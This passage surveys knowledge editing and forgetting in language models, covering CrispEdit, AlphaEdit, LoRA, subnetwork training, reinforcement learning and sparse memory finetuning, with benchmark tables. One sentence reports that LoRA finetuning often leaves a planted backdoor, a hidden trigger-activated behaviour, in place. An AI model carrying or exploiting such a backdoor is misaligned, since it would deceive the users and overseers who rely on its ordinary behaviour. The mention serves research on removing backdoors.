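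In the earlier example, ordinary text used the first input direction with strength 1 and the second with strength 0.1. Suppose that the model's predictions are sensitive to the first output direction with strength 1 and to the second with strength 0.01. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the two methods allow different changes:

| Weight change | Curvature | AlphaEdit | CrispEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads input 1, writes output 1 | 1 | forbidden | forbidden |
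| Reads input 2, writes output 1 | 0.1 | allowed | forbidden |
| Reads input 1, writes output 2 | 0.01 | forbidden | allowed |
| Reads input 2, writes output 2 | 0.001 | allowed | allowed |

AlphaEdit forbids the change in the third row, although it is nearly harmless. That change alters the layer's output on a lot of ordinary text, but in a direction that hardly affects the predictions. AlphaEdit allows the change in the second row because ordinary text rarely uses that input, but when it does, the change matters.

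Ikram and colleagues prove that any change in AlphaEdit's exact null space also has zero curvature. If a change leaves the layer's output the same for every reference input, the rest of the model receives the same vectors and makes the same predictions. A change with zero curvature need not lie in that null space, so they describe AlphaEdit as the more restrictive method. But the proof covers only exact null spaces, whereas both methods use thresholds. In the table, neither set of allowed changes contains the other. AlphaEdit's usual projector removes so few directions on Llama-3-8B that in practice it looks too permissive.

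CrispEdit then finetunes on the edits with projected gradients, in layers 19 to 23 of Llama-3-8B. This doesn't require identifying the subject of each fact. The optimiser, Adam, rescales the step for each weight separately, so an update may leave the allowed directions even if the gradient lies within them.

### Adding new edits to the statistics

The basic method trains on all the edits together. CrispEdit-Seq handles edits that arrive over time, so it must also protect the earlier ones. After each batch (100 edits in the tests), it computes $A$ and $S$ on the text of the new edits, adds them to running averages, and uses those averages to build the mask for the next batch. The averages stay the same size, and the program can discard the text of past edits. MEMIT's history term similarly keeps only one matrix.

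The program adds another approximation by averaging $A$ and $S$ separately, so their product also pairs the inputs of the reference text with the output gradients of the edits, and vice versa. The details of the calculation also seem to matter. When Ikram and colleagues computed the statistics from the answers alone, 12% of the edits worked, compared with 71.1% when they used the prompts and answers together. That comparison also used different batch sizes, and they don't know the cause.

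### Three thousand edits to Llama-3-8B

The main comparison applied 3,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and let the model answer freely, with another language model grading the answers. "With context" means that the prompt included an instruction to answer the question, and "without context" means that it contained only the question. The results for ZsRE were:

| Method | Edits, with context | Edits, without context | MMLU | IFEval | ARC | GSM8K | Time |
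|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 2.1 | 2.9 | 69.5 | 69.3 | 58.0 | 73.5 | – |
| MEMIT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 22.9 | 0.0 | 23.5 | 0.0 | 9 h 27 min |
| MEND | 0.0 | 0.0 | 22.9 | 18.2 | 26.0 | 0.0 | 58 min |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1 | 48.1 | 52.7 | 47.7 | 40.5 | 45.5 | 7 h 19 min |
| Finetuning | 46.8 | 9.9 | 69.3 | 45.0 | 43.0 | 50.0 | 5 min |
| LoRA | 9.1 | 18.7 | 67.8 | 70.8 | 56.0 | 71.0 | 47 min |
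| Adam-NSCL | 16.6 | 1.9 | 69.2 | 29.6 | 42.0 | 39.5 | 29 min |
| UltraEdit | 20.0 | 22.7 | 69.3 | 72.5 | 54.5 | 73.0 | 3 min |
| LocBF-FT | 69.5 | 25.2 | 69.5 | 70.1 | 54.0 | 75.5 | 22 min |
| CrispEdit | 80.5 | 57.4 | 69.5 | 67.9 | 55.0 | 76.0 | 4 min |
| CrispEdit-Seq | 71.1 | 72.8 | 67.8 | 70.2 | 52.0 | 74.0 | 44 min |

IFEval tests instruction following, ARC tests science question answering, and GSM8K tests school mathematics. CrispEdit wrote the most edits with context and kept all four ability scores close to their original values. AlphaEdit wrote nearly as many but reduced the model's mathematics score by more than a third. CrispEdit's rise on GSM8K from 73.5 to 76.0 means little, because the test used 200 questions and chance alone would move the score by about three points.

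Adam-NSCL also finetunes with projected gradients but, like AlphaEdit, it avoids the input directions that ordinary text uses. It did far worse, so taking the outputs into account seems to matter. Ikram and colleagues found the same in a small image classifier, where they could compute the exact Hessian. Projection with the Gauss-Newton matrix or K-FAC came close to the exact result, but projection based on inputs alone didn't.

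However, a method can retain general ability well without using curvature. LocBF-FT, which finetunes a single well-chosen layer, preserved the benchmark scores equally well and wrote 69.5% of the edits with context. It fell behind CrispEdit at 10,000 edits, scoring 53.5% to CrispEdit's 77.4%. By then, AlphaEdit's GSM8K score had fallen to zero and only 0.3% of its edits worked.

On the other two datasets, CounterFact and WikiBigEdit, AlphaEdit was sometimes the better editor:

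| Dataset and method | Edits, with context | Edits, without context | MMLU | IFEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, AlphaEdit | 74.9 | 50.5 | 47.4 | 32.9 | 37.5 |
| CounterFact, LocBF-FT | 61.1 | 10.9 | 69.4 | 65.0 | 74.0 |
| CounterFact, CrispEdit | 79.4 | 38.4 | 69.3 | 67.5 | 76.5 |
| CounterFact, CrispEdit-Seq | 66.5 | 39.1 | 67.9 | 68.5 | 73.0 |
| WikiBigEdit, AlphaEdit | 72.9 | 73.9 | 58.5 | 61.6 | 58.0 |
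| WikiBigEdit, LocBF-FT | 50.4 | 16.7 | 69.2 | 73.2 | 73.5 |
| WikiBigEdit, CrispEdit | 77.0 | 28.4 | 69.3 | 70.5 | 74.0 |
| WikiBigEdit, CrispEdit-Seq | 66.7 | 40.8 | 69.2 | 68.8 | 73.0 |

The largest gap is on WikiBigEdit without context, where 73.9% of AlphaEdit's edits worked, compared with 28.4% of CrispEdit's. CrispEdit's success rate was 77.0% with context, so the model had learned the new facts but often failed to give them when the question came without context. This is a serious weakness for someone who wants corrections to hold however users phrase their questions.

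AlphaEdit also had the harder task, because it applied its edits in sequence while the basic CrispEdit trained on all of them at once. A fairer comparison is with CrispEdit-Seq, which also edits in sequence. It made about as many successful ZsRE edits with context as AlphaEdit, and fewer on the other two datasets. But it preserved general ability better, scoring 73 or above on GSM8K for all three datasets, while AlphaEdit scored between 37.5 and 58.0.

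CrispEdit did worse on a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B. After 3,000 ZsRE edits, IFEval fell from 48.3 to 32.8 and ARC from 52.0 to 42.0, though GSM8K held steady. AlphaEdit did more damage, leaving this model with almost none of its ability. CrispEdit's headline figure of less than 1% average loss of ability applies only to Llama. A smaller model may have less capacity for 3,000 new facts.

### How much reference text, and how strict a threshold

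Ikram and colleagues took their reference text from Wikipedia. Varying the number of samples, with $\gamma$ at 0.9 and the ZsRE edits, gave a surprising result:

| Reference samples | Edits, with context | IFEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain finetuning) | 46.8 | 45.0 | 50.0 |
| 10 | 53.6 | 48.8 | 57.5 |
| 50 | 69.8 | 68.3 | 74.0 |
| 100 | 74.2 | 68.1 | 75.0 |
| 500 | 78.4 | 72.3 | 75.0 |
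| 10,000 | 71.2 | 68.4 | 73.0 |
| 100,000 | 69.9 | 68.3 | 72.0 |

Fifty Wikipedia passages were enough to protect mathematics and instruction following, even though Wikipedia contains few examples of either. These abilities evidently depend on directions that the model uses for almost any text. But AlphaEdit's specificity fell steadily as its sample of preserved facts shrank. The two results are compatible because specificity depends on many separate facts, which 50 passages can't cover.

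The threshold has more effect than the paper suggests. On ZsRE, general ability stayed stable from $\gamma = 0.5$ to $0.99$, but only 37.8% of edits worked at the strictest setting, compared with 80.5% at $0.7$. On CounterFact, the loosest setting lowered the GSM8K score from 73.5 to 43.5 and the IFEval score from 69.3 to 50.4. The best value was therefore 0.7 for ZsRE and 0.9 for CounterFact. The main comparison uses those values but runs the competing methods with default settings, which probably favours CrispEdit somewhat.

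The drop at $\gamma = 0.99$ matches what Yang and colleagues found when they made AlphaEdit's projector stricter. FisherEdit's soft penalty leaves every direction available, but it goes back to scoring each weight separately. Their CounterFact comparison leaves out CrispEdit, so it is unclear which compromise is better.

### What flat directions can hide

Curvature describes the loss only near the original weights. For example, the term $w^4$ has zero curvature at $w = 0$, yet moving $w$ from 0 to 2 adds 16 to the loss. CrispEdit limits the directions of an update but not its length, and its algorithm does not use the tolerance $\varepsilon$ from the original problem. In the image-classifier experiment, Ikram and colleagues recomputed the projection whenever the weights had changed by more than 25%, but for language models they computed the reference statistics only once. The stable scores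 after 10,000 edits suggest that Llama stayed within a safe range, but the method does not guarantee this.

A deeper problem is that $G$ averages over the reference set. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1 on every passage, and another has a curvature of 100 on the one passage in 10,000 that mentions a particular company and 0 on the rest. The second direction's average curvature is only 0.01, so CrispEdit would treat it as nearly flat, although moving the weights along it could erase a fact about the company.

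Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tested what such directions contain. They computed K-FAC statistics for the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-2 and deleted the low-curvature parts of the weights in three layers. The share of the original performance that remained depended heavily on the task:

| Ability | Performance retained |
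|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78% on the chief executives of companies but barely changed on common relations, such as a country's largest city. In one arithmetic problem, the edited model wrote exactly the same reasoning as the original model, but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

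Merullo and colleagues deleted part of the weights, which is much harsher than adding an update, and they worked on different matrices from those CrispEdit edits. CrispEdit's steady GSM8K scores show that arithmetic can survive updates in low-curvature directions. But its results on neighbouring facts match the warning. On CounterFact, measured in the standard way, specificity fell from 89.4 to 55.2 with CrispEdit and to 52.3 with its sequential version. With AlphaEdit it fell only to 69.1, although AlphaEdit did much more damage to general ability.

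A larger reference set doesn't solve this, because each rare fact then makes up a smaller share of the average. Someone who needs to protect particular knowledge, such as a company's product information, would have to give it extra weight in the reference set or test it separately. The same applies to behaviour that Wikipedia text doesn't exercise, such as refusing dangerous requests. None of the five benchmarks in the CrispEdit comparison measures such refusals.

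## Finetuning a few directions or a few weights

CrispEdit needs statistics from ordinary text to decide how the weights may change. A simpler approach is to train only a small part of the model, in the hope that most of its knowledge stays intact. Developers already train this way with LoRA, mainly to save memory.

### What LoRA changes

LoRA freezes a weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

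$$W' = W + BA$$

Suppose $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, so training adjusts 131,072 numbers, 0.8% of the original count. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged model.

The product $BA$ is still a full matrix with 16.8 million entries, and it acts on every input. For a key $k$, the layer's output changes by $BAk$. Multiplying by $A$ takes the dot product of the key with each of 16 directions, and $B$ maps the results to a change in the output. The output is guaranteed to stay the same only if the key is perpendicular to all 16 directions.

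To see how much harm this does, write the update as $BA = \sum_j \sigma_j u_j v_j^{\top}$, its singular value decomposition. Each $v_j$ is a direction along which the update reads its input, $u_j$ is the direction in which it shifts the output, and $\sigma_j$ is its strength. The $u_j$ are perpendicular to one another, so the squared disturbance to the preserved keys is a plain sum:

$$\|BAK_0\|^2 = \sum_j \sigma_j^2\,\|K_0^{\top}v_j\|^2$$

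The rank of an edit only limits its number of terms, so edits of the same rank can cause different amounts of disturbance. In the two-key example, the unpenalised edit and the projected edit both have rank one. The unpenalised edit reads along $(0.6, 0.8)$ and causes a disturbance of $0.424|r|^2$, while the projected edit reads along $(0, 1)$ and causes $0.156|r|^2$, although the projected edit is a quarter larger.

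Each gradient step moves the rows of $A$ towards keys from the new data, and those keys probably share many of their strongest directions with ordinary text. The 16 directions therefore probably carry more of a typical key's squared length than the 0.4% or so that random directions would.

The identity also holds only for a single layer with fixed inputs. LoRA usually changes many layers, so the keys shift too. Wu separates the effect of the weight changes from the effect of the shifting keys, and finds that LoRA's total drift kept growing over all seven tasks.

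### LoRA's record

In the best-known comparison of LoRA and full finetuning, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on programming and mathematics and measured forgetting with three tests of common sense and school science. After 20 billion tokens of Python code, full finetuning scored 26.3% on a programming test and 54.5% on the common sense and science tests. LoRA at rank 256 scored 22.4% and 61.7%.

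When the training data was question-and-answer pairs about programming, LoRA at rank 256 learned as much as full finetuning and forgot less. When the training data was mathematical web pages, LoRA had about the same retention as full finetuning (61.6% against 61.3%) but solved far fewer problems (20.3% against 29.3%).

*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) compared models that fitted the new task equally well and found that LoRA forgot less than full finetuning, so learning less does not fully explain the difference. At high learning rates, however, LoRA forgot more, and its updated matrices contained many "intruder dimensions", strong directions unlike any in the original matrix.

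Low forgetting can also come with poor overall accuracy. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), BERT learned several language tasks in a row. Forgetting was 19.9% with full finetuning and 0.6% with LoRA, but full finetuning ended with higher average accuracy (64.5% against 59.5%) because it had learned enough more to make up for the forgetting.

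Newer models show much the same trade-off. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, trained four of them on 5,000 invented news articles. Two of the models gave these results:

| Model and method | New facts | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 15.5 | 80.7 | 49.9 |
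| Full finetuning | 40.9 | 65.8 | 24.5 |
| Full finetuning, gentler learning rate | 36.3 | 76.7 | 45.2 |
| LoRA | 35.6 | 75.9 | 43.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 20.1 | 85.3 | 20.9 |
| Full finetuning | 35.1 | 68.1 | 14.7 |
| Full finetuning, gentler learning rate | 33.9 | 82.0 | 20.5 |
| LoRA | 31.0 | 80.8 | 19.3 |

LoRA prevented most of the damage, but on these two models full finetuning did at least as well once it took smaller steps. The comparison isn't quite fair to LoRA, because it ran at the learning rate chosen for full finetuning, and Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA's best rate is about ten times higher. At a higher rate, LoRA would probably have learned more and perhaps forgotten more.

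The choice of directions matters as well as their number. *Least but not Last* (2026) started adapters from different principal components of the original weights. In one set of tests, starting from the largest components led to 4.6 points of forgetting, compared with 2.1 for the smallest, with similar accuracy on the new tasks. Plain LoRA caused slightly more forgetting than full finetuning in those tests (6.6 points against 5.3). *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) also found substantial forgetting with plain LoRA and recovered about 4 points by adding a curvature penalty.

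Retention is undesirable when someone has planted a backdoor in a model, a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the prompt sets off. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) reports that full finetuning tends to overwrite the backdoor, while LoRA often leaves it in place.

### Separate directions for each task

O-LoRA (2023) is designed to give each task in a sequence its own directions. It trains a new pair $B_t$, $A_t$ for every task, freezes the earlier pairs, and penalises overlap between the rows of $A_t$ and those of the earlier $A$ matrices. If the penalty reaches zero, no two tasks' updates depend on the same direction of the input.

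Making the adapters orthogonal doesn't necessarily prevent interference between tasks. Suppose the first adapter reads along $(1, 0)$ and the second along $(0, 1)$. An input from the first task might have the key $(0.8, 0.6)$, and the second adapter would then shift its output by 0.6 times the adapter's strength. InfLoRA (2024) reduces this interference by choosing directions along which earlier tasks' inputs have only small components, then fixing $A_t$ and training only $B_t$. In the identity, this makes $\|K^{\top}v_j\|$ small for the old tasks' keys, much as AlphaEdit does for encyclopedic facts.

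Either way, the space is finite. A layer whose inputs have 4,096 components has room for 256 perpendicular sets of directions at rank 16, but only 16 sets at rank 256. Once the space is full, a new task must overlap with an earlier one. InfLoRA's stricter condition can fill the space sooner, because a task's inputs may use far more directions than its adapter has. If ten tasks each used about 410 directions that no other task used, none would be left. Tasks that share directions fill the space more slowly, but then a new task can't change the layer's response to the shared directions, which may be the ones it needs most. Ignoring lightly used directions makes room for new tasks but causes the same leakage as in AlphaEdit.

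This may be why separate directions did best on varied tasks with Gemma in Ning and colleagues' comparison, but not on biomedical tasks, which were presumably more alike.

Perpendicular changes still accumulate, as they do over a sequence of edits. By Wu's formula, a hundred equal shifts in perpendicular directions move a model's internal vectors ten times as far as one shift does. Keeping tasks in separate directions also does not protect pretrained knowledge, since the model may use any of those directions to process ordinary text.

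### Training a chosen subnetwork

Another way to limit an update is to train a small selection of the existing weights and freeze the rest. In *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023) gave an early reason to think this could work. They finetuned a whole model and then searched for the weights that carried the new skill. Copying about 0.01% of the finetuned weights into the original model, a step they call grafting, recovered more than 95% of the finetuned performance. Most of the changes were evidently unnecessary for the task, but the method identifies the useful ones only after full finetuning.

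CiMEO, which Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Subnetwork Localization for Efficient Continual Learning in Large Language Models*, introduce, chooses the weights beforehand:

1. Label the instructions. A language model assigns each training instruction to one of six categories from Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme from education research: memory, understanding, application, analysis, evaluation and creation.
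2. Score the weights. For each category $c$, the program asks the model to name the category of $M$ sample instructions, and averages the size of the gradient for each weight $\theta_k$:

$$A_k^{(c)} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left|\frac{\partial L(x_m, y_m)}{\partial\theta_k}\right|$$

3. Select the weights. In each weight matrix, the top $p$% by this score become the subnetwork for that category.
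4. Route the training. A frozen classifier assigns every new example to a category, and the example changes only that category's weights. The optimiser keeps its running statistics for those weights alone, which saves memory.

The score in the second step measures how much a weight matters for *naming* the kind of thinking an instruction calls for. It is less clear that the same weights matter for doing that thinking.

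Jiang and colleagues found that any two subnetworks overlapped by less than 0.002%, which they take as a sign that the model already separates the six categories. Such a small overlap is less surprising if each subnetwork contains few weights, since two random selections of 0.4% of the weights would share only 0.0016% of all weights.

Training different weights for each task doesn't guarantee that the tasks won't interfere, either. In the earlier example where the predictions depended on $w_1 + w_2$, we could train only $w_1$ on one task and only $w_2$ on another, and training on the second task would still undo the effect of training on the first.

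They trained a small Qwen3 model on 1.4 million instructions and compared CiMEO with 15 other methods, including these:

| Method | HumanEval-CN | GaokaoBench | CMMLU | C-Eval | GSM8K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.3 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 58.0 | 66.9 | 26.9 |
| Full finetuning | 3.1 | 11.4 | 0.0 | 67.4 | 39.3 | 24.2 |
| LoRA | 3.7 | 7.0 | 0.0 | 60.4 | 68.1 | 27.8 |
| LoRA-FA | 6.1 | 9.6 | 48.4 | 60.9 | 66.0 | 38.2 |
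| CiMEO | 25.0 | 7.0 | 28.9 | 66.2 | 67.6 | 38.9 |
| CiMEO, random weights | 0.6 | 4.3 | 0.0 | 57.2 | 67.6 | 26.0 |

HumanEval-CN tests programming, GSM8K tests school mathematics, and the other three use exam questions. CiMEO has the highest average, but the CMMLU scores are hard to trust. CMMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and a score of zero almost certainly means that the answers were in the wrong format. Without CMMLU, CiMEO still averages 41.4 against 38.6 for the next best method, but that lead comes entirely from the programming test. Every method used the same learning rate, which was probably too low for LoRA, and the figures for one competitor, PiSSA, are identical to those for full finetuning.

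CiMEO seems to avoid the loss of mathematical ability that full finetuning caused. The scores for random weights are more informative about sparsity. They are close to the untrained model's, so the random subnetwork forgot little mainly because it learned little.

### How far the outputs move

A rival explanation of forgetting starts from a comparison of two kinds of training and doesn't involve counting weights. Supervised finetuning raises the probability of answers that somebody supplies. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Training data is on-policy when it comes from the model in its current state.

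In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on seven image-and-text tasks in a row, using either supervised finetuning or reinforcement learning. Both methods could change every weight. By the end, scores had fallen from their best on each task by an average of 10.4 points with supervised finetuning and 2.3 points with reinforcement learning. The model's MMLU-Pro score fell from 47.5 to 30.6 after supervised finetuning but rose slightly to 48.3 after reinforcement learning.

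Supervised finetuning used ten times the learning rate in that experiment, which could explain part of the gap. It also learned one of the tasks, questions about pathology images, far better than reinforcement learning did (62.2 against 41.3). But in *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of models with different settings, compared them at equal accuracy on the new task, and found that reinforcement learning still caused less forgetting.

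Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to how far each method moves the model's predictions. Suppose a network must say whether a digit is even, and any even number counts as a correct answer. For some image, it gives "4" a probability of 30%, "8" 10%, and odd numbers 60%. Reinforcement learning rewards both even answers, so it can keep their proportions and end at 75% for "4" and 25% for "8". Supervised examples that always say "8" push the network towards 100% on "8". Both solutions are correct, but the KL divergence of the new predictions from the old ones is 0.92 for the first and 2.30 for the second. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards converges to the correct solution with the smallest such divergence.

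One test of the idea used a small network that had learned to recognise both digits and clothing. When it was finetuned on digits alone, the KL divergence on digits explained 96% of the variation in how much it forgot about clothing. For language models the figure was 71%. Supervised finetuning on labels chosen to minimise the divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This is good evidence that the training target matters more than the algorithm.

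*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) also traces the advantage to on-policy data. Supervised finetuning on answers from the original model wasn't enough, but having the model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data greatly reduced forgetting. Removing the explicit KL penalty from reinforcement learning usually made little difference, which Lai and colleagues also found. On-policy training doesn't need a reward either. In the self-distillation finetuning described in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026), a copy of the model is shown a worked demonstration and scores the text that the model writes without it.

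*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) studies a theoretical model with one "old" and one "new" behaviour. It shows that supervised finetuning on new data alone ends with no probability left on the old behaviour, while KL-regularised reinforcement learning retains it. However, the comparison favours reinforcement learning because its target includes the old behaviour.

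### Where this explanation falls short

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, suspected that earlier tests were too easy, because Lai and colleagues used datasets released two to seven years before the model. They chose five newer tasks, such as navigation and financial charts. Reinforcement learning still forgot less than supervised finetuning, but it forgot a lot. Averaged over the tasks, the score for the best standard form of reinforcement learning fell from 70.1 immediately after training on each task to 55.9 at the end of the sequence, while the score for supervised finetuning fell from 62.8 to 40.3.

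Luo and colleagues argue that the divergence should be measured on the old tasks. They prove that the average reward on an old task can fall by at most

$$B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}D}$$

where $B$ is the range of the reward, $H$ is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and $D$ is the average KL divergence per token on that task. Divergence on the new task is a useful substitute only if the two tasks are similar. The bound is loose. With rewards between 0 and 1 and answers of 100 tokens, guaranteeing a drop of no more than 10 points requires $D$ to be at most 0.0002.

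Padmanabhan and colleagues found that divergence on the new data did not reliably predict forgetting when language models learned from documents. The correlation between the two ranged from +0.22 to +0.54 on the news articles, but was negative in three of four cases on biomedical text. Training on the model's own rephrasings of the documents didn't reliably help. That result is weaker evidence against Chen and colleagues than it looks, because the original model wrote all the rephrasings before training began.

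Documents also come without a reward, so ordinary reinforcement learning can't be used on them. DiSC, the method of Padmanabhan and colleagues, trains the model to match the predictions a frozen copy makes for each sentence after reading the sentences before it. On Qwen2.5-7B, it learned more news than full finetuning (44.2 against 40.9), and the model's instruction-following score fell only from 80.7 to 77.7.

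### Dense updates that forget little

These results weaken the claim that sparsity protects a model from forgetting. Earlier work had suggested that reinforcement learning forgets less because it changes few weights. Shenfeld and colleagues traced this apparent sparsity to bfloat16, a low-precision number format. The next value it can store after 1 is about 1.008, so a smaller update may leave a weight of 1 unchanged. When they repeated the training in a more precise format, the sparsity disappeared and performance stayed the same. The weight changes also had full rank. An update can evidently change nearly every weight and still cause little forgetting.

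In their small network, the size of the weight change predicted forgetting much less well than the KL divergence did. Weight change accounted for 34% of the variation in forgetting, or 58% when they weighted each change by its Fisher importance, as EWC does.

Protecting particular weights can still help. Luo and colleagues penalised changes to the weights that had moved most during earlier tasks, which raised the final score from 55.9 to 67.3. Protecting the same number of random weights raised it only to 56.2. The benefit depended on which weights the method chose, as with CiMEO's random subnetwork.

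An update's effect on old behaviour depends on which inputs it changes the predictions for, and by how much. Limiting the number of trainable weights is a poor way to control this effect in an ordinary layer, because most inputs use most of the weights. It is more likely to work in a layer where each input uses only a few of the weights.

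## Sparse memory finetuning

A memory layer holds a table of about a million rows, called slots, and the model reads only about a hundred of them for each token. In sparse memory finetuning, which Lin and colleagues introduced in October 2025, each training step changes a few hundred or a few thousand slots and leaves the rest of the model frozen.

### How a memory layer works

A memory layer takes the place of one of a transformer's feedforward layers. Each slot has a key and a value, both of them vectors that the model learns in pretraining. In the editing methods above, the key was the layer's input. Here the keys belong to the slots, and the layer compares its input with them:

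1. A learned projection turns the input $x$ into a query $q(x)$.
2. The layer scores each slot by the dot product of its key with the query, and selects the $k$ slots with the highest scores. Call this set $I$.
3. A softmax turns those $k$ scores into positive weights $s_i$ that add up to 1.
4. The layer adds up the values $v_i$ of the selected slots, each multiplied by its weight.
5. A gate that depends on the input scales each component of the result.

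In symbols, with $K_I$ for the keys of the selected slots,

$$s = \mathrm{softmax}(K_I\,q(x)), \qquad y = \sum_{i\in I} s_i v_i, \qquad \text{output} = \big(y \odot \mathrm{silu}(x^{\top}W_1)\big)^{\top}W_2$$

$W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned matrices. The function $\mathrm{silu}(z) = z\cdot\mathrm{sigmoid}(z)$ is close to zero when $z$ is very negative and close to $z$ when $z$ is large and positive, so the gate can let some components of $y$ through and suppress others.

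Suppose $k$ is 2 and the two best slots score 2 and 1. The softmax gives them weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the other slots contribute nothing. If the two best slots hold the single numbers 10 and 4 as their values, $y$ is about 8.4.

A layer usually runs several of these lookups, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own queries and keys, but all heads share one table of values, and the layer sums their results.

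Lin and colleagues used a 1.3-billion-parameter model and replaced the feedforward layer in the middle, layer 12 of 22, with a table of about a million slots, each holding a value of 1,024 numbers. For each token, four heads read 32 slots each, for a total of 128 reads. (The paper also gives a figure of 1,024 reads, which does not follow from its settings.) Each token therefore uses about 131,000 of the table's billion numbers, whereas the original feedforward layer had 50 million weights.

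### Finding the best slots among a million

In step 2, comparing one query with a million keys of 512 components each would take over 500 million multiplications, ten times as many as the old feedforward layer needed. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (Lample, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to get the same answer with about a thousandth of the work.

A memory layer stores two lists of half-keys instead of a list of full keys. With 1,024 half-keys in each list, pairing every entry in the first with every entry in the second gives 1,048,576 full keys, one per slot. The layer splits the query in half too, so a slot's score is the sum of two half-scores. To find the best 32 slots, the layer picks the best 32 half-keys from each list, adds the two half-scores for each of the 1,024 possible pairs, and keeps the 32 pairs with the highest totals.

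This search is exact. If a half-key is not among the best 32 in its list, at least 32 others in that list score higher. Swapping each of these into a full key that contains the original half-key gives 32 full keys that score higher, so the original full key cannot be in the top 32.

A small test model with a million slots processed 35,700 words per second with product keys, compared with 1,200 with ordinary keys. But each half-key is shared by 1,024 slots, so changing it during finetuning would alter how the model finds all of them. Sparse memory finetuning avoids this by training only the values.

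### From product keys to billions of memory parameters

Lample and colleagues aimed to increase model capacity without adding computation, and did not test forgetting. They trained models on 28 billion words of news. A 12-layer model with one memory layer predicted new articles slightly better than a 24-layer model without one (a perplexity of 15.6 against 16.0, where lower is better) and ran almost twice as fast. When the memory had a million slots, the model read only 26% of them on the test text, but normalising the queries raised this to 80%.

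*Memory Layers at Scale* (Berges, Oğuz and colleagues, 2024) added the gate and let three layers share one table. The largest table had 64 million slots and 128 billion parameters. Attached to a 1.3-billion-parameter model, it raised accuracy on NaturalQuestions from 7.8 to 20.8 and the score on TriviaQA from 32.6 to 62.1. Llama 2 7B, which took ten times as much computation to train, scored 25.1 and 64.0. *UltraMemV2* (2025) reports a related design with 120 billion parameters.

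The gains were largest on factual questions, so memory layers seem well suited to storing facts. Berges and colleagues hoped that sparse updates would also reduce forgetting, but they didn't test this.

### What a changed slot can affect

Let $T$ be the set of slots that finetuning changes. The layers below the memory layer are frozen, as are its keys and queries. A given text therefore reads the same slots after training as before, with the same weights, and only the contents of the slots in $T$ differ. If $\Delta v_i$ is the change to a slot's value, the layer's result before the gate changes by

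$$\Delta y(x) = \sum_{i\,\in\,T\cap I(x)} s_i(x)\,\Delta v_i$$

Most slots in a memory table have a weight of exactly zero for any given token, so changing those slots leaves the output for that token exactly the same, however large the changes are. AlphaEdit's guarantee, by contrast, was only approximate because ordinary text uses every direction of a feedforward layer's input at least slightly.

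The earlier two-key example applies here if the new fact reads slot 1 with weight 0.6 and slot 2 with weight 0.8, while the preserved fact reads only slot 1, with weight 1. (The new fact's weights don't add up to 1, but that doesn't affect the argument.) Training both slots repeats the unprotected edit, which moved the preserved fact from 3 to 3.6. Training only slot 2 writes the new fact in full and leaves the preserved fact at 3, as AlphaEdit's projection did.

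Unrelated tokens should also overlap less often. Two random sets of 128 slots from a table of a million have about a 1 in 64 chance of sharing a slot, whereas the earlier estimate for a feedforward layer was about 41 shared units per pair.

The protection is weaker for whole passages than for single tokens. Attention layers above the memory pass information from each token to later ones, so a passage is safe only if none of its tokens reads a changed slot. A passage of 64 tokens makes 8,192 reads. Even if the reads were random, about four would land on a set of 500 changed slots. Real reads are far from random because the model uses some slots for almost any text, so it matters a great deal which slots are changed.

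### Choosing the slots

Ordinary gradient descent on a memory table is already sparse, because a slot that no token in the batch reads has a gradient of zero. But Lin and colleagues found that the model still forgot when they trained every slot that the batch read.

A batch of 64 sequences with 64 tokens each makes up to 524,288 reads and reaches an estimated 1,000 to 100,000 different slots. Many of these slots have little to do with the new fact. Jessy Lin's blog post about the work, *continual learning problem*, gives the example of a model that reads three slots after the words "Barack Obama was". One may hold something about Obama, while another may help the model predict what kind of word follows "was". Changing the second slot would affect predictions across a lot of unrelated text.

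To tell the two apart, Lin and colleagues borrowed TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), a standard formula from document search. It ranks a word as important to a document if the word is common there and rare in other documents. Here a slot takes the place of the word, and a training batch takes the place of the document:

$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)}\,\cdot\,\log\frac{|B|+1}{n(i)+1}$$

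The count $c(i)$ is the number of times the current batch reads slot $i$. The set $B$ contains background batches of ordinary text, and $n(i)$ is the number of these batches that read slot $i$ at least once.

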